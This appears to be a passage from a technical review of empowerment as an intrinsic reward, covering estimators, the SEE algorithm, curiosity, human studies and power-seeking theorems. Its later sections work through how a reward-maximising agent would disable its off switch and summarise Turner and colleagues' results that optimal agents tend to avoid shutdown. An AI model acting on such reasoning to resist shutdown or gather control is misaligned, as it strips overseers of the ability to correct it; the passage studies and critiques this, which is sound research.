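Noise increases the value of a longer reach, but someone has to choose the width of the noise, and that choice can be easy to overlook. In *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019), which introduced DADS, the program divides changes of state by their standard deviation in the current batch, and the model then predicts the scaled changes as a mixture of Gaussians of fixed width. The unit of distance is therefore the typical size of a recent change, which grows as the robot learns to move faster.

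*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) proposes a different remedy. It rewards a skill for how far it travels under a learned distance that is larger for changes the agent finds harder to make, so the score no longer measures information.

To check for saturation, a researcher can double the number of skills, retrain, and see whether the score rises by about one bit. The researcher can also add a little noise to the states and refit the decoder. If a millimetre of noise removes most of the score for a dog-sized robot, the skills led to states that differed by only roughly a millimetre or less.

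### Control over something that does not matter

Even a perfect estimate can lead the agent to a useless place, as in the example of the remote control with 1,000 channels. Suppose the world contains a register, a memory cell that holds one of 256 values. An agent next to it can write any value in one step, which gives the agent log2 256 = 8 bits of empowerment. Moving on an open grid gives it 3.70 bits over two steps, and more than 8 bits only with a horizon of at least eleven steps. An agent that maximises empowerment over two steps will therefore stay by the register, even if nothing else in the world depends on the stored value.

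The usual answer is to restrict which variables count as the outcome. Dai, Xu and colleagues count only the state of the object, because a robot could otherwise raise its empowerment trivially by moving its own body. When they trained skills on the simulated arm with DIAYN alone, the arm moved in different directions but did not interact with the box. When they added object-only empowerment to the reward, it learned to push the box in several directions and to lift it. They present this comparison, which is based on watching the skills, as preliminary. A version of DADS for a four-legged robot uses only horizontal position as the outcome, and the Crafter agent described earlier uses only its inventory.

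In each case the designers chose the variables using what they knew about the tasks. Dai, Xu and colleagues could leave out the robot's body because they wanted the robot to handle objects. For a dancing robot, only the body would matter. A learned representation that leaves out whatever the agent can't influence, like the one Bastankhah and colleagues studied, doesn't help, because it would keep the register, which the agent controls completely.

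A rule against all registers would be too broad, because bank balances and notebooks also store values. Stored values differ in what else depends on them. If the right number in the register opens a door, the designer can count only the agent's location when measuring empowerment and use a horizon long enough for the agent to pass through the door. The register then adds to empowerment only through the rooms it lets the agent reach. This works only if location is what matters, which someone still has to decide.

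Recomputing empowerment with one variable left out at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each variable. If leaving out the register lowers the total from 11.70 bits to 3.70, the register is what attracts the agent. The researcher still has to judge whether those 8 bits are worth having.

### A test procedure

The first step is to run the estimator on a small world where empowerment can be computed exactly. The world should include states with a wide range of empowerment and at least one noisy control. The earlier examples would do. In the grid, two-step empowerment is 2.58 bits in a corner and 3.70 bits in the open, while the faulty control gives 0.53 bits. The researcher should check the estimates against the exact values, comparing both the order of the states and the number of bits, and then repeat the test with two independent copies of the world.

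Testing an estimator in one easy environment isn't enough. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* compared empowerment maps from five methods, including DIAYN and DADS. For a ball in a box, all five gave high values in the middle and low values near the walls. For the pendulum, only Latent-GCE and the method of Karl and colleagues came close to the map calculated from the equations of motion. The paper also trained each estimator from ten random starting points and compared how much the average estimate varied, which is an easy check to run on any method.

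In worlds too large for an exact calculation, a simulator may still give the probability of each outcome under each action. Poole and colleagues show how to use these probabilities to bound the mutual information from below and above. Putting them in place of the network's scores in the contrastive formula gives a lower bound on average. Also leaving the true action out of the mean in the denominator gives an upper bound. Both bounds are for the mutual information under the source distribution that produced the samples, so they bracket the capacity only if that distribution maximizes the mutual information.

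The second step is to test the estimator on a control case where the actions have no influence. The researcher adds a button that does nothing, or shuffles the actions among the records so that they are unrelated to the outcomes, and then retrains the whole estimator. The estimate should be zero. Repeating this with, for example, twenty different shuffles shows how large an estimate can get by chance, and a state that scores no higher than that has not been shown to have any empowerment. For a robot arm, a natural control is the state of an object while it is out of the arm's reach.

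The third step is to test the decoder on new trials. The researcher freezes it, draws actions or skills from the source distribution and runs the same number of trials from each state. Because the decoder was not trained on these trials, their average score is an unbiased estimate of a lower bound. A decoder that has only memorised its training records will score poorly.

The researcher should record both how often the decoder's first guess is right and the probability it gives the true action. In the room that scored 1.49 bits, the decoder always ranks the true action first, which is enough to show that the room's empowerment is the full 2 bits and that the low score comes from the decoder's probabilities.

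The last step is to measure behaviour without using the estimate. The Latent-GCE experiments measured a pendulum's distance from the upright position and the average height of a hopping robot's torso over 200 steps. In the DADS experiments, a second controller combined learned skills to try to steer a four-legged robot to goals. It succeeded with DADS skills and failed with DIAYN skills, although both methods seek skills with distinguishable effects. A poor result in such a test could also come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, so it does not by itself prove that the estimate is wrong.

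A more direct version measures empowerment from the agent's behaviour, without an estimator. The researcher picks one of sixteen outcomes at random and asks the agent to bring it about. If the agent succeeds every time, it has at least four bits of effective empowerment from that state. But the result depends on which sixteen outcomes the researcher chooses. If they are sixteen values of the register, an agent that has done nothing except rewrite the register will pass this test as well as the other three tests.

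## Training an agent on the reward and what it then does

To use empowerment as a reward, an agent has to solve one problem inside another. The inner problem is to estimate how much control it could exert from a given state. The outer problem is to learn a policy that reaches states where this estimate is high. The policy maximises the expected value of

E(s₀) + γ E(s₁) + γ² E(s₂) + …

so every state along the way needs its own estimate.

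Because the return includes the empowerment of later states, the agent can give up some control now for more control later. Suppose its current state has 3 bits of empowerment, and reaching a state with 4 bits means crossing ten cells with 2 bits each. With γ at 0.99, staying gives a discounted total of 300 bits and going gives about 380, so the agent goes. With γ at 0.8, staying gives 15 bits and going about 12, so it stays. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stay in either case.

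The two problems also depend on each other. The empowerment estimate is reliable only where the agent has practised its skills, and the policy that determines where it practises is itself guided by the estimate.

### Two policies in one episode

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues solve both problems together. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), starts from a skill-learning method and adds a policy that seeks out states with high empowerment.

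Each episode has two stages. In the first, the agent takes a fixed number of steps under the potential policy, which is meant to reach empowered states. The program records the state where this stage ends and draws a random skill z. In the second stage, the agent follows the skill policy with that z until the episode ends. A classifier then learns to recognise the skill from the recorded state and a state at a random later time, and the skill policy receives reward when the classifier can easily recognise its skills.

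The skill policy also has a critic, a network that predicts how much reward a skill will earn from a given state. For each state the agent passes through, SEE samples eight skills and averages the critic's predictions for them from that state. This average is the empowerment estimate, which the potential policy receives as its reward. SEE doesn't need a forward model because the critic predicts the skills' future reward without predicting future states.

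If the critic is accurate, the expected value of the average is a lower bound on the effective empowerment of the current skills, and therefore also on the potential empowerment of the state. Ji and colleagues also prove that the mutual information from a fixed starting state never falls if the program alternates between fitting the classifier perfectly and improving the skills greedily. They acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold for neural networks.

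The skill reward has two terms:

reward = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ · log(average of e^f over 1,024 skills)

Here f is the classifier's score for the skill in use. The first term alone makes skills go further, as in the method of Zheng and colleagues, which SEE builds on. SEE uses only this term for the first 30% of training, raises λ from 0 to 1 over the next 50%, and keeps it at 1 for the remaining 20%. The critic estimates a lower bound on empowerment only when λ is 1, and that estimate can't exceed log2 1,024 = 10 bits.

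### Two robots and a survival game

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in four simulated settings. Ant and AntSoccer use the same four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball but differ in which variables count as the outcome. In BuilderBench, a gripper can push three cubes around in a corner. Craftax-Classic is a fast version of the survival game Crafter.

| Test | Variables that count | Where the potential policy leads | What the skills do |
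|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 numbers describing the robot and the ball | The centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | The ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The cubes' positions | A spot behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | The 12 features of the inventory | More materials, a crafting table and tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

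The robot tests measured the distance to the centre, the ball or the cubes after 100 steps, so the result does not depend on the empowerment estimate. The potential policy consistently reached the right place over five training runs. Policies trained with Latent-GCE and with the decoder method of Mohamed and Rezende barely moved in Ant and did not reliably stay near the ball in AntSoccer. When the Latent-GCE policy did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the robot can do less with it.

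These two methods measure open-loop empowerment, over fixed plans of 100 and 30 steps. A fixed plan that long gives little control over a robot that must keep its balance, so part of SEE's advantage probably comes from using skills that react to the robot's state. Ji and colleagues also had to write much of the code for both methods, because neither had a complete public version, but their versions reproduced the published pendulum result, in which Latent-GCE found the upright position and the other method did not.

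Craftax-Classic is the hardest of the four tests. The agent sees only part of the world, described by 1,345 numbers, and chooses among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating an enemy, but the agent gets no reward for them. After a billion steps, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier intrinsic-reward method that Ji and colleagues cite reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training.

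This comparison calls for caution because the billion steps do not include extra practice, in which the program copies a state from the game and tries new skills from it. This practice adds 0.9 steps for every step counted, so the agent had almost twice as much experience as was counted. It also requires a simulator whose states can be copied, so this version of SEE depends on something a physical robot doesn't have.

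The choice of variables helps too. Ji and colleagues chose the inventory by hand, and many of the game's achievements, such as collecting a material, making a tool or placing a table, change the inventory. An agent that seeks control over its inventory is therefore also working towards those achievements. The result shows that empowerment over well-chosen variables can lead to complex behaviour, but choosing those variables took knowledge of the game.

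### Gathering, building and surviving

Researchers had long predicted that empowerment would lead agents to gather resources, rebuild their surroundings and stay alive, but had shown this only in small worlds. In Craftax-Classic, the agent collected wood and saplings, made a crafting table and used it to make tools. In one episode, it collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword in the first 100 steps. Using skills that started from that point, it made a pickaxe, planted a tree, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy.

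Early in training, the agent also surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues describe this as building a house. The barrier probably protects the agent, but placing a plant or table also changes the inventory, so a skill could earn reward for placing things even if there were no enemies.

The agent learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. This follows from the objective, because a dead agent has no control over anything. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it did not learn the more complex crafting.

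The main examples of these behaviours each come from a single training run, though for building, Ji and colleagues also show pictures from the other four. They do not report how often the agent built a shelter or whether it survived longer with one, so this evidence is much weaker than the achievement counts.

### Which parts of the method matter

Ji and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SEE to test which were necessary. In one version, the agent followed either the potential policy or a skill in each episode, always from the usual starting state. The potential policy ended far from both the centre of the arena and the cubes, and it collected few achievements in Craftax-Classic. The skills had never started from the places the potential policy needed to evaluate, so the critic had little basis for its predictions there.

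Another test concerned which starting states are used to train the classifier. The definition of empowerment requires comparing skills that begin in the same state. In Ant, a classifier trained this way overfitted to tiny movements, so the estimate rose although the robot barely moved. The standard robot version therefore treats any state along a skill's path as a possible starting state, which is further from the definition but gives the classifier more varied examples. In Craftax-Classic, this looser version made the estimated empowerment collapse, though the agent still unlocked many achievements.

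They also replaced the classifier's simple form, which compares the representations of two states by subtraction, with a more flexible network. This raised the estimate in Ant, but the robot covered less of the arena. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 cells, compared with 539 for the standard version. Ji and colleagues warn that the estimates of different versions aren't directly comparable, so they also measured behaviour.

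In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked far fewer achievements when λ was fixed at 1, which made the skill reward match the mutual information from the start. It unlocked more than nine, the most of any setting, with λ fixed at 0, but the critic then no longer estimated a bound on empowerment. The standard version is a compromise between the two, and its λ had only reached 0.4 after a billion steps. The achievement count is therefore good evidence for the two-stage method, but weaker evidence that maximising empowerment produces the behaviour.

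### Adding curiosity

The poor result with λ at 1 fits the more general problem that an agent seeking only control has little reason to explore. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied how this changes as the agent's model improves. They compared empowerment with two curiosity rewards, novelty and information gain. Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's model.

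The grid world contained walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which the agent slipped at random. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. It started in a corner, and the way out led through a narrow gap between walls and lava. The first set of agents kept a table of the transitions they had observed, with position and direction as the state.

Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states. It also often died by sliding into the lava, because it kept returning to the ice to learn a pattern that didn't exist. In theory, information gain should fade once more data no longer helps, but the agent did not reliably tell randomness from ignorance. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died.

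The second agent stayed in the corner for two reasons. First, its model initially treated every outcome as equally likely whatever the agent did, so untried states appeared to offer no control. Second, the researchers measured empowerment over a single step. With three actions, one-step empowerment is at most log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and every ordinary floor cell provides that maximum, so even with a perfect model the agent would have had no reason to leave. A longer horizon might have given it one, so the experiment shows the weakness of one-step empowerment more than of empowerment in general.

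Adding the two rewards worked better than using either alone. Information gain drew the agent to places it did not know, and empowerment drew it away from the ice once it had learned that its actions had little effect there. The agent with both rewards explored most of the world and discovered more states per death.

Mantiuk and colleagues then gave the same rewards to agents based on Dreamer, a system that learns its own compressed states from images. The novelty-seeking agent hardly explored, because its representation of familiar places kept changing slightly and made them look new. The empowerment-seeking agent explored its starting room but did not get through the gap. They calculated its reward using equally likely actions instead of maximizing over source distributions. Combining the rewards still helped, but less than before.

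In a final test, agents first trained on intrinsic rewards alone and then had to reach goals in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared agents better in predictable worlds, while empowerment prepared them better when walls or obstacles moved at random. In the predictable worlds, the agent rewarded for empowerment settled in open areas away from walls and lava. In the random ones, it kept moving to preserve its influence, while the agent rewarded for information gain watched the walls. Combinations of the rewards generally matched or beat the best single reward.

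Massari and colleagues also found that which intrinsic reward works better depends on the task. Their agents were also rewarded for reaching a goal. In a world of three connected rooms, the curious agent needed about 330,000 steps to learn the task reliably, the empowerment-inspired agent 670,000, and an agent without an intrinsic reward 6.7 million. In a world where the agent had to fetch a key from behind one door to open another, the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest, needing 210,000 steps to the curious agent's 280,000. In another world with a key, the three agents did not differ significantly.

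### Reaching a good place and staying there

If the model is good and exploration is over, an agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the best-connected state it can find and stays there. In Ant, that state was the centre of the arena. Critics object that such an agent collects options and never uses them. A theorem about the preference for central states belongs to the discussion of power-seeking.

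Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose an alternative that they call the maximum occupancy principle. At each step, the agent's reward is

α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, A)

where α and β set the weight of each term. The first term is the entropy of the agent's own choices, and the second is the randomness of what follows from them. Empowerment subtracts this second kind of randomness, whereas maximum occupancy ignores it or, if β is above zero, rewards it.

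More importantly, empowerment uses a source distribution over actions that the agent only imagines, while maximum occupancy uses the policy it follows. At a crossing with five distinguishable moves, an agent that stands still has 2.32 bits of empowerment at every step. With α at 1 and β at 0, its maximum-occupancy reward is zero because it always does the same thing. To earn 2.32 bits, it would have to choose all five moves equally often.

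In tests, the empowerment agent's behaviour varied less than the maximum-occupancy agent's. One world had four rooms with food in a corner of each, and the agent lost a unit of energy with every step. The agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, while the maximum-occupancy agent ate when it had to and visited all four rooms. In another test, the agent had to stop a pole on a moving cart from tipping more than 36 degrees. The empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright, while the maximum-occupancy agent swung it from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the empowerment agent's behaviour varied only because of errors in the estimate, so a more accurate estimate would make it even more repetitive.

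The empowerment agents were greedy, always choosing the accessible state with the highest empowerment. An agent that maximised the discounted sum of empowerment might have crossed a doorway to reach a better room, but it would have had no reason to keep moving once it got there.

Maximum occupancy also has problems. In one version of the four-room world, the agent's moves in one room had random results. Agents with a higher β spent more time there, much as a curious agent is drawn to a screen of static. A higher γ reduced the attraction, because an agent that plans further ahead avoids places where it can't reliably get food. Designers also sometimes want an agent to stay put. Empowerment kept walkers and pendulums upright in work by Karl and colleagues and in the Latent-GCE paper, and an agent that valued variety would be worse at that.

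Ji and colleagues answer the objection differently. They say the potential policy increases empowerment and the skills then use it, so an agent with both policies does not stand still forever. In AntSoccer, the robot first walks to the ball, and its estimated empowerment rises on the way. It then kicks the ball somewhere and loses the advantage of being next to it.

This works only in part. In SEE, the agent does not decide when to stop accumulating options. The researchers set the switch at 100 steps in all four tests, and the skill that follows is random. The objective does not determine which options are worth using or when to go back for more. For the agent to do something useful, a task or a person still has to choose the skill. The potential policy then prepares the agent for goals it doesn't yet know, as the key did in the locked room.

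### Do people seek empowerment?

Psychologists have looked for a similar preference in people. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players begin with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Making new elements is the only reward in the game. The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements that players can make with it, which is 83 for "human" and 1 for "alien".

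Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment, and more likely to continue playing after making such elements. Recent successes in themselves made them less likely to continue. The players couldn't have known the true empowerment values, but they could guess that a human is more useful than an alien. When Brändle and colleagues ran a version of the game whose elements had no recognisable meanings, the effect of empowerment disappeared, as would be expected if people estimate empowerment from a model of the world, since removing the meanings made their model useless. Uncertainty was among the other influences on the players' choices.

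In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them what the game was about. They recorded what each player did and used it to calculate the entropy of the states visited, information gain, and one-step empowerment. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain had no consistent relationship with achievements. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a better guide than empowerment early in exploration, but a worse one later.

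The correlation doesn't show that players were trying to increase their empowerment. The researchers summed empowerment over all states, using only the transitions the player had experienced and treating anything untried as uncontrollable. A player who explores more therefore gets a higher total almost automatically, whatever their motive. The researchers also trained agents on rewards based on entropy and information gain, but not on empowerment, so the study can't show whether an empowerment reward would have closed the gap between agents and adults.

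*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* tested preferences more directly, with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. They saw three machines that turned a star into another star. The first always made the same size, the second made a size that depended on the slot the star went into, and the third made a random size. With three slots and three sizes, the second machine gives its user 1.58 bits of control. The other two give none, although the researchers call the first one "purely controllable".

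When asked which machine they would keep to make new things for work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the one with 1.58 bits. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of adults and 31% of children chose it, and both groups chose the random machine more often than they had for work. The children divided their choices for play about evenly among the three machines. Empowerment predicts the choice for work fairly well, but it gives no reason to prefer a random machine for play.

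## Whether maximising empowerment is power-seeking

An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks control as its goal, which follows almost directly from the definition of empowerment. A separate question is whether agents with almost any other goal also seek control, as a means to that goal. The argument that they do relies on a theorem whose assumptions trained AI systems may not meet.

### When control is the goal

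Suppose an agent's reward is its empowerment, which is 2 bits at every step while it runs and 0 once an operator switches it off. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its discounted total reward is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits if it keeps running indefinitely and 2 bits if it stops after this step.

The agent would therefore give up all its control for up to 21 steps to prevent the shutdown. If disabling the switch takes k steps during which the agent controls nothing, its total is 20 · 0.9^k bits, which is more than 2 as long as k is at most 21.

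The switch lowers the agent's expected total even when nobody is about to use it. If the operator presses it with a probability of 10% after each step, the expected total is 2/(1 − 0.9 · 0.9) = 10.5 bits, so removing the switch would add 9.5 bits. If only the agent can press the switch, "off" becomes one more outcome it can bring about. If the agent's 2 bits came from four outcomes, a fifth raises its empowerment to 2.32 bits, which gives it a reason to hold the switch but no reason to press it.

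These calculations assume that the agent's model includes the switch and what it does. The kind of control the agent seeks also depends on which variables count as the outcome. The Crafter agent gathered materials because its designers measured its empowerment over its inventory. An agent that can set a register to any of 256 values has 8 bits of empowerment, even if it has no influence over anybody. So an empowerment maximiser seeks power by construction, but it may be a kind of power that nobody else would want or notice.

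### When control is a means

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

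They start with a measure of how well placed an agent is to pursue a goal it doesn't yet have:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here the reward function R gives every state a reward, and V*_R(s) is the discounted total reward an agent would collect from s by acting optimally for R. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

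Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave expects a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can move in one step to any of n states, and stay there, picks the one with the highest reward. The expected value of that reward is n/(n + 1), so POWER is 2/3 with two states and 3/4 with three.

The same kind of counting shows which choices tend to be optimal. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four lasting states, where it is switched off in one and still running in the other three. If the four rewards are independent and identically distributed, with no ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. It is therefore optimal to avoid being switched off for three quarters of the goals drawn this way, although none of them rewards survival itself.

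### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't rely on one distribution of rewards, so they start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with Pac-Man. The player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A fruit has the highest reward in four of them, and death has it in two.

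"Most reward functions" has a technical meaning here. It means that for every reward function, at least as many of its reassignments favour the one option as favour the other. Turner and colleagues prove several results of this form:

- If the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of those open to it in another, with the states relabelled, the better-connected state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of rewards. This holds at every γ.
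- At a fork, suppose one action leads to a copy of everything the other leads to, perhaps with more besides, and the agent can reach those states only by choosing now. Then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, again at every γ.
- An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay for ever. A switched-off agent can't go anywhere else, so if it has other places to stay, most reward functions make it optimal never to enter the off state.

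The shutdown result applies most broadly because it requires little symmetry in the environment, but it concerns very patient agents. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state, so under independent, identically distributed rewards it is as likely to prefer the off state as any other single state it could enter next.

All of this assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, rewards that depend on states, and an exactly optimal policy. The copies must also be exact, and irregular randomness in the environment can make them inexact. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

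It is also not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. In one example, an agent can go to a junction from which it can reach three lasting outcomes, or to a second from which it can reach only two of them. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the first junction has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But going to the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

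### How POWER differs from empowerment

For an agent that can move to any of n places in one step and stay there, both measures rise with n, but at very different rates.

| Places within reach | POWER, uniform rewards | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 4.00 |

Each doubling of the number of reachable places adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER can never exceed 1. The two measures rank these states in the same order but can rank gambles differently. Suppose a path leads with equal probability to a state with 16 reachable places or to a dead end with one. The path's average empowerment is 2 bits, more than the 1.58 bits of a state that is certain to offer three places, but its average POWER is 0.72, less than that state's 0.75. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore take the gamble,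 while one that maximises POWER under uniform rewards would choose the certain three places.

Empowerment and POWER also differ over steps the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can go back and forth between two states in one step each way, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.01, so a patient agent that seeks POWER chooses mainly on the basis of what it can't reverse. One-step empowerment on the grid, by contrast, rises from 1.58 bits in a corner to 2.32 in the open, although the agent can cross between them in two moves.

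Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure of control than empowerment. Empowerment depends on a choice of horizon, and in one of their examples its value keeps alternating between even and odd horizons, however long the horizon gets. It also doesn't account for the route. Suppose an agent walks through one of two rooms into one of two gardens. In the first house, each room opens onto its own garden. In the second, both rooms open onto both gardens, so the agent can choose the room and the garden independently. Empowerment is one bit in either house, over one step or two. But if the reward for each room and garden is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest total the agent can get over the two steps averages 1.23 in the first house and 1.33 in the second. Turner and colleagues concede that a version of empowerment that measured control over whole paths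 might deal with this.

Unlike empowerment, POWER requires a distribution over goals. If that distribution rewards only the off state, the off state has the highest POWER.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

No trained system is exactly optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a condition weaker than optimality. They treat a decision-maker as a function from a parameter, such as a reward function, to the probability of each outcome. The function is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A, some reassignment of the parameter makes it favour B. In the simplest case, the same reassignment works for every parameter setting that favours A, so at least as many settings favour B as favour A. If n reassignments work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

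Many procedures meet this condition. Picking the outcome with the lowest reward meets it, because the lowest reward is also more likely to fall in the larger set. A simple learner that tries five actions, estimates their rewards and then repeats the best also meets it, because it repeats one of the other four actions in at least four times as many settings as it repeats any given one. A procedure that always picks A doesn't meet the condition, whatever its reward function.

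Whether an agent's behaviour looks like self-preservation depends on what the parameter is attached to, even though the mathematics is the same. Suppose an agent has five first moves, and four of them kill it. If its training attaches rewards to moves, most reward functions favour one of the four, and the agent dies. If its training attaches rewards to where the agent ends up, most reward functions favour the one safe move, because far more outcomes lie beyond it.

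Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for exploration, probably could be redirected. They speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, because a good method is one people can use for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow with capability, and its absence in weak systems would be poor evidence that strong ones lack it.

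### From reward functions to trained systems

The theorems compare reward functions, but training produces a network. Turner himself argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a network that pursues reward. Rewards adjust the network during training, and its behaviour in new situations depends on how those adjustments generalise. A policy that learned to deliver parcels may keep delivering them when something else would earn more reward.

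Retargetability requires that different rewards in training lead to correspondingly different behaviour afterwards. A network can meet this condition without pursuing reward, which partly answers the objection that trained networks may not pursue it. Whether networks meet the condition for outcomes such as avoiding shutdown is an empirical question, and Turner and Tadepalli label their own step from the theorem to advanced AI as speculation.

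Assuming that an agent acts optimally also exaggerates what it can do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five final states, two of which each require the agent to find one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the starting state's POWER is 0.50 for an agent that knows nothing, 0.75 once it can reach three of the states, and 0.83 when it knows about all five. Until the agent finds the two rare actions, it is better off in the part of the world that the original measure ranks lower.

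Another objection is that the theorem counts reward functions, but designers do not pick them at random. If designers reward a system for switching off on request, its reward function belongs to the minority, and the size of the majority is irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but answer that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but the theorem does not provide evidence for it.

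The count also depends on how finely the model divides up the world. In the example with four lasting states, suppose the model recorded which of three people had pressed the switch. "Off" would then be three states instead of one, and the probability that the best state is a running one would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, even though the world itself was the same. In practice a running agent can usually reach far more distinct states than a stopped one, so the imbalance is real, but its size depends partly on how the modeller chooses to define the states.

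J. Dmitri Gallow tested the broader thesis with decision theory in his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He also imagined an agent whose desires are selected at random. He found that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later. He found no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. His result and the theorems both show a preference for keeping options open, but it is still disputed how much of what people fear as power-seeking follows from that preference.

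The theorems are therefore best read as giving a default expectation. If all we know about a system is that it is capable, patient and pursues an arbitrary goal, we should expect it to avoid shutdown, but knowing how it was trained gives us better evidence of whether it will.

### Empowered states are central states

For an agent that is rewarded for empowerment, the remaining question is where the reward leads and what the control is good for. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a theorem about the first part. Every policy the agent could follow from a state s produces some distribution over future states. Call the set of all these distributions P(s). Then

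E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of KL(p ‖ q)

The distribution q is a centre, chosen to minimise the KL divergence to the furthest distribution the agent can produce. That minimum radius is the agent's empowerment. For example, if the agent can go with certainty to any of four places, the best centre gives each place a probability of 1/4. The divergence between this centre and certainty of being in one place is log2 4 = 2 bits, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. The theorem also covers noisy worlds, where empowerment can't be calculated by counting places.

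Empowerment can also be expressed in terms of time. Suppose the agent keeps trying skills from the same starting state until it reaches a given place. It needs four tries on average if it picks one of four such skills at random each time, but only one if it picks the right skill. Empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers, again 2 bits. This explains why doorways score well, since the choice of skill there greatly affects where the agent ends up.

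A "central" state can be away from the middle of the floor. Ji and colleagues built a five-by-five grid with a key at the top of a hallway and cells the agent could enter only with the key. The agent first fetched the key and then walked to the middle square. They also compared two eight-by-eight grids, each divided by a wall with one opening, which was central in the first grid and in a corner in the second. With γ at 0.5, empowerment was highest at the opening in the first grid, but in the middle of each half in the second. With γ at 0.95, empowerment followed the position of the opening in both grids.

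### Whether control helps with unknown goals

Salge and colleagues had conjectured that seeking empowerment would benefit a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version. The agent first learns a set of skills. Somebody then draws a reward for each state from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most. Call the expected result J. With I for the mutual information between skills and future states, in bits, they show that

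J ≥ about 0.34 · I

Each reward's variance equals the number of states, so splitting every state into two does not change the result. Like POWER, J averages the best attainable return over many goals, but J allows only the skills the agent has learned.

The guarantee is loose. If four skills each lead with certainty to a different place, and we ignore the time spent at the start, the skills carry 2 bits. The bound is therefore 0.69, but J is actually 2.06. The gap widens as the number of places grows.

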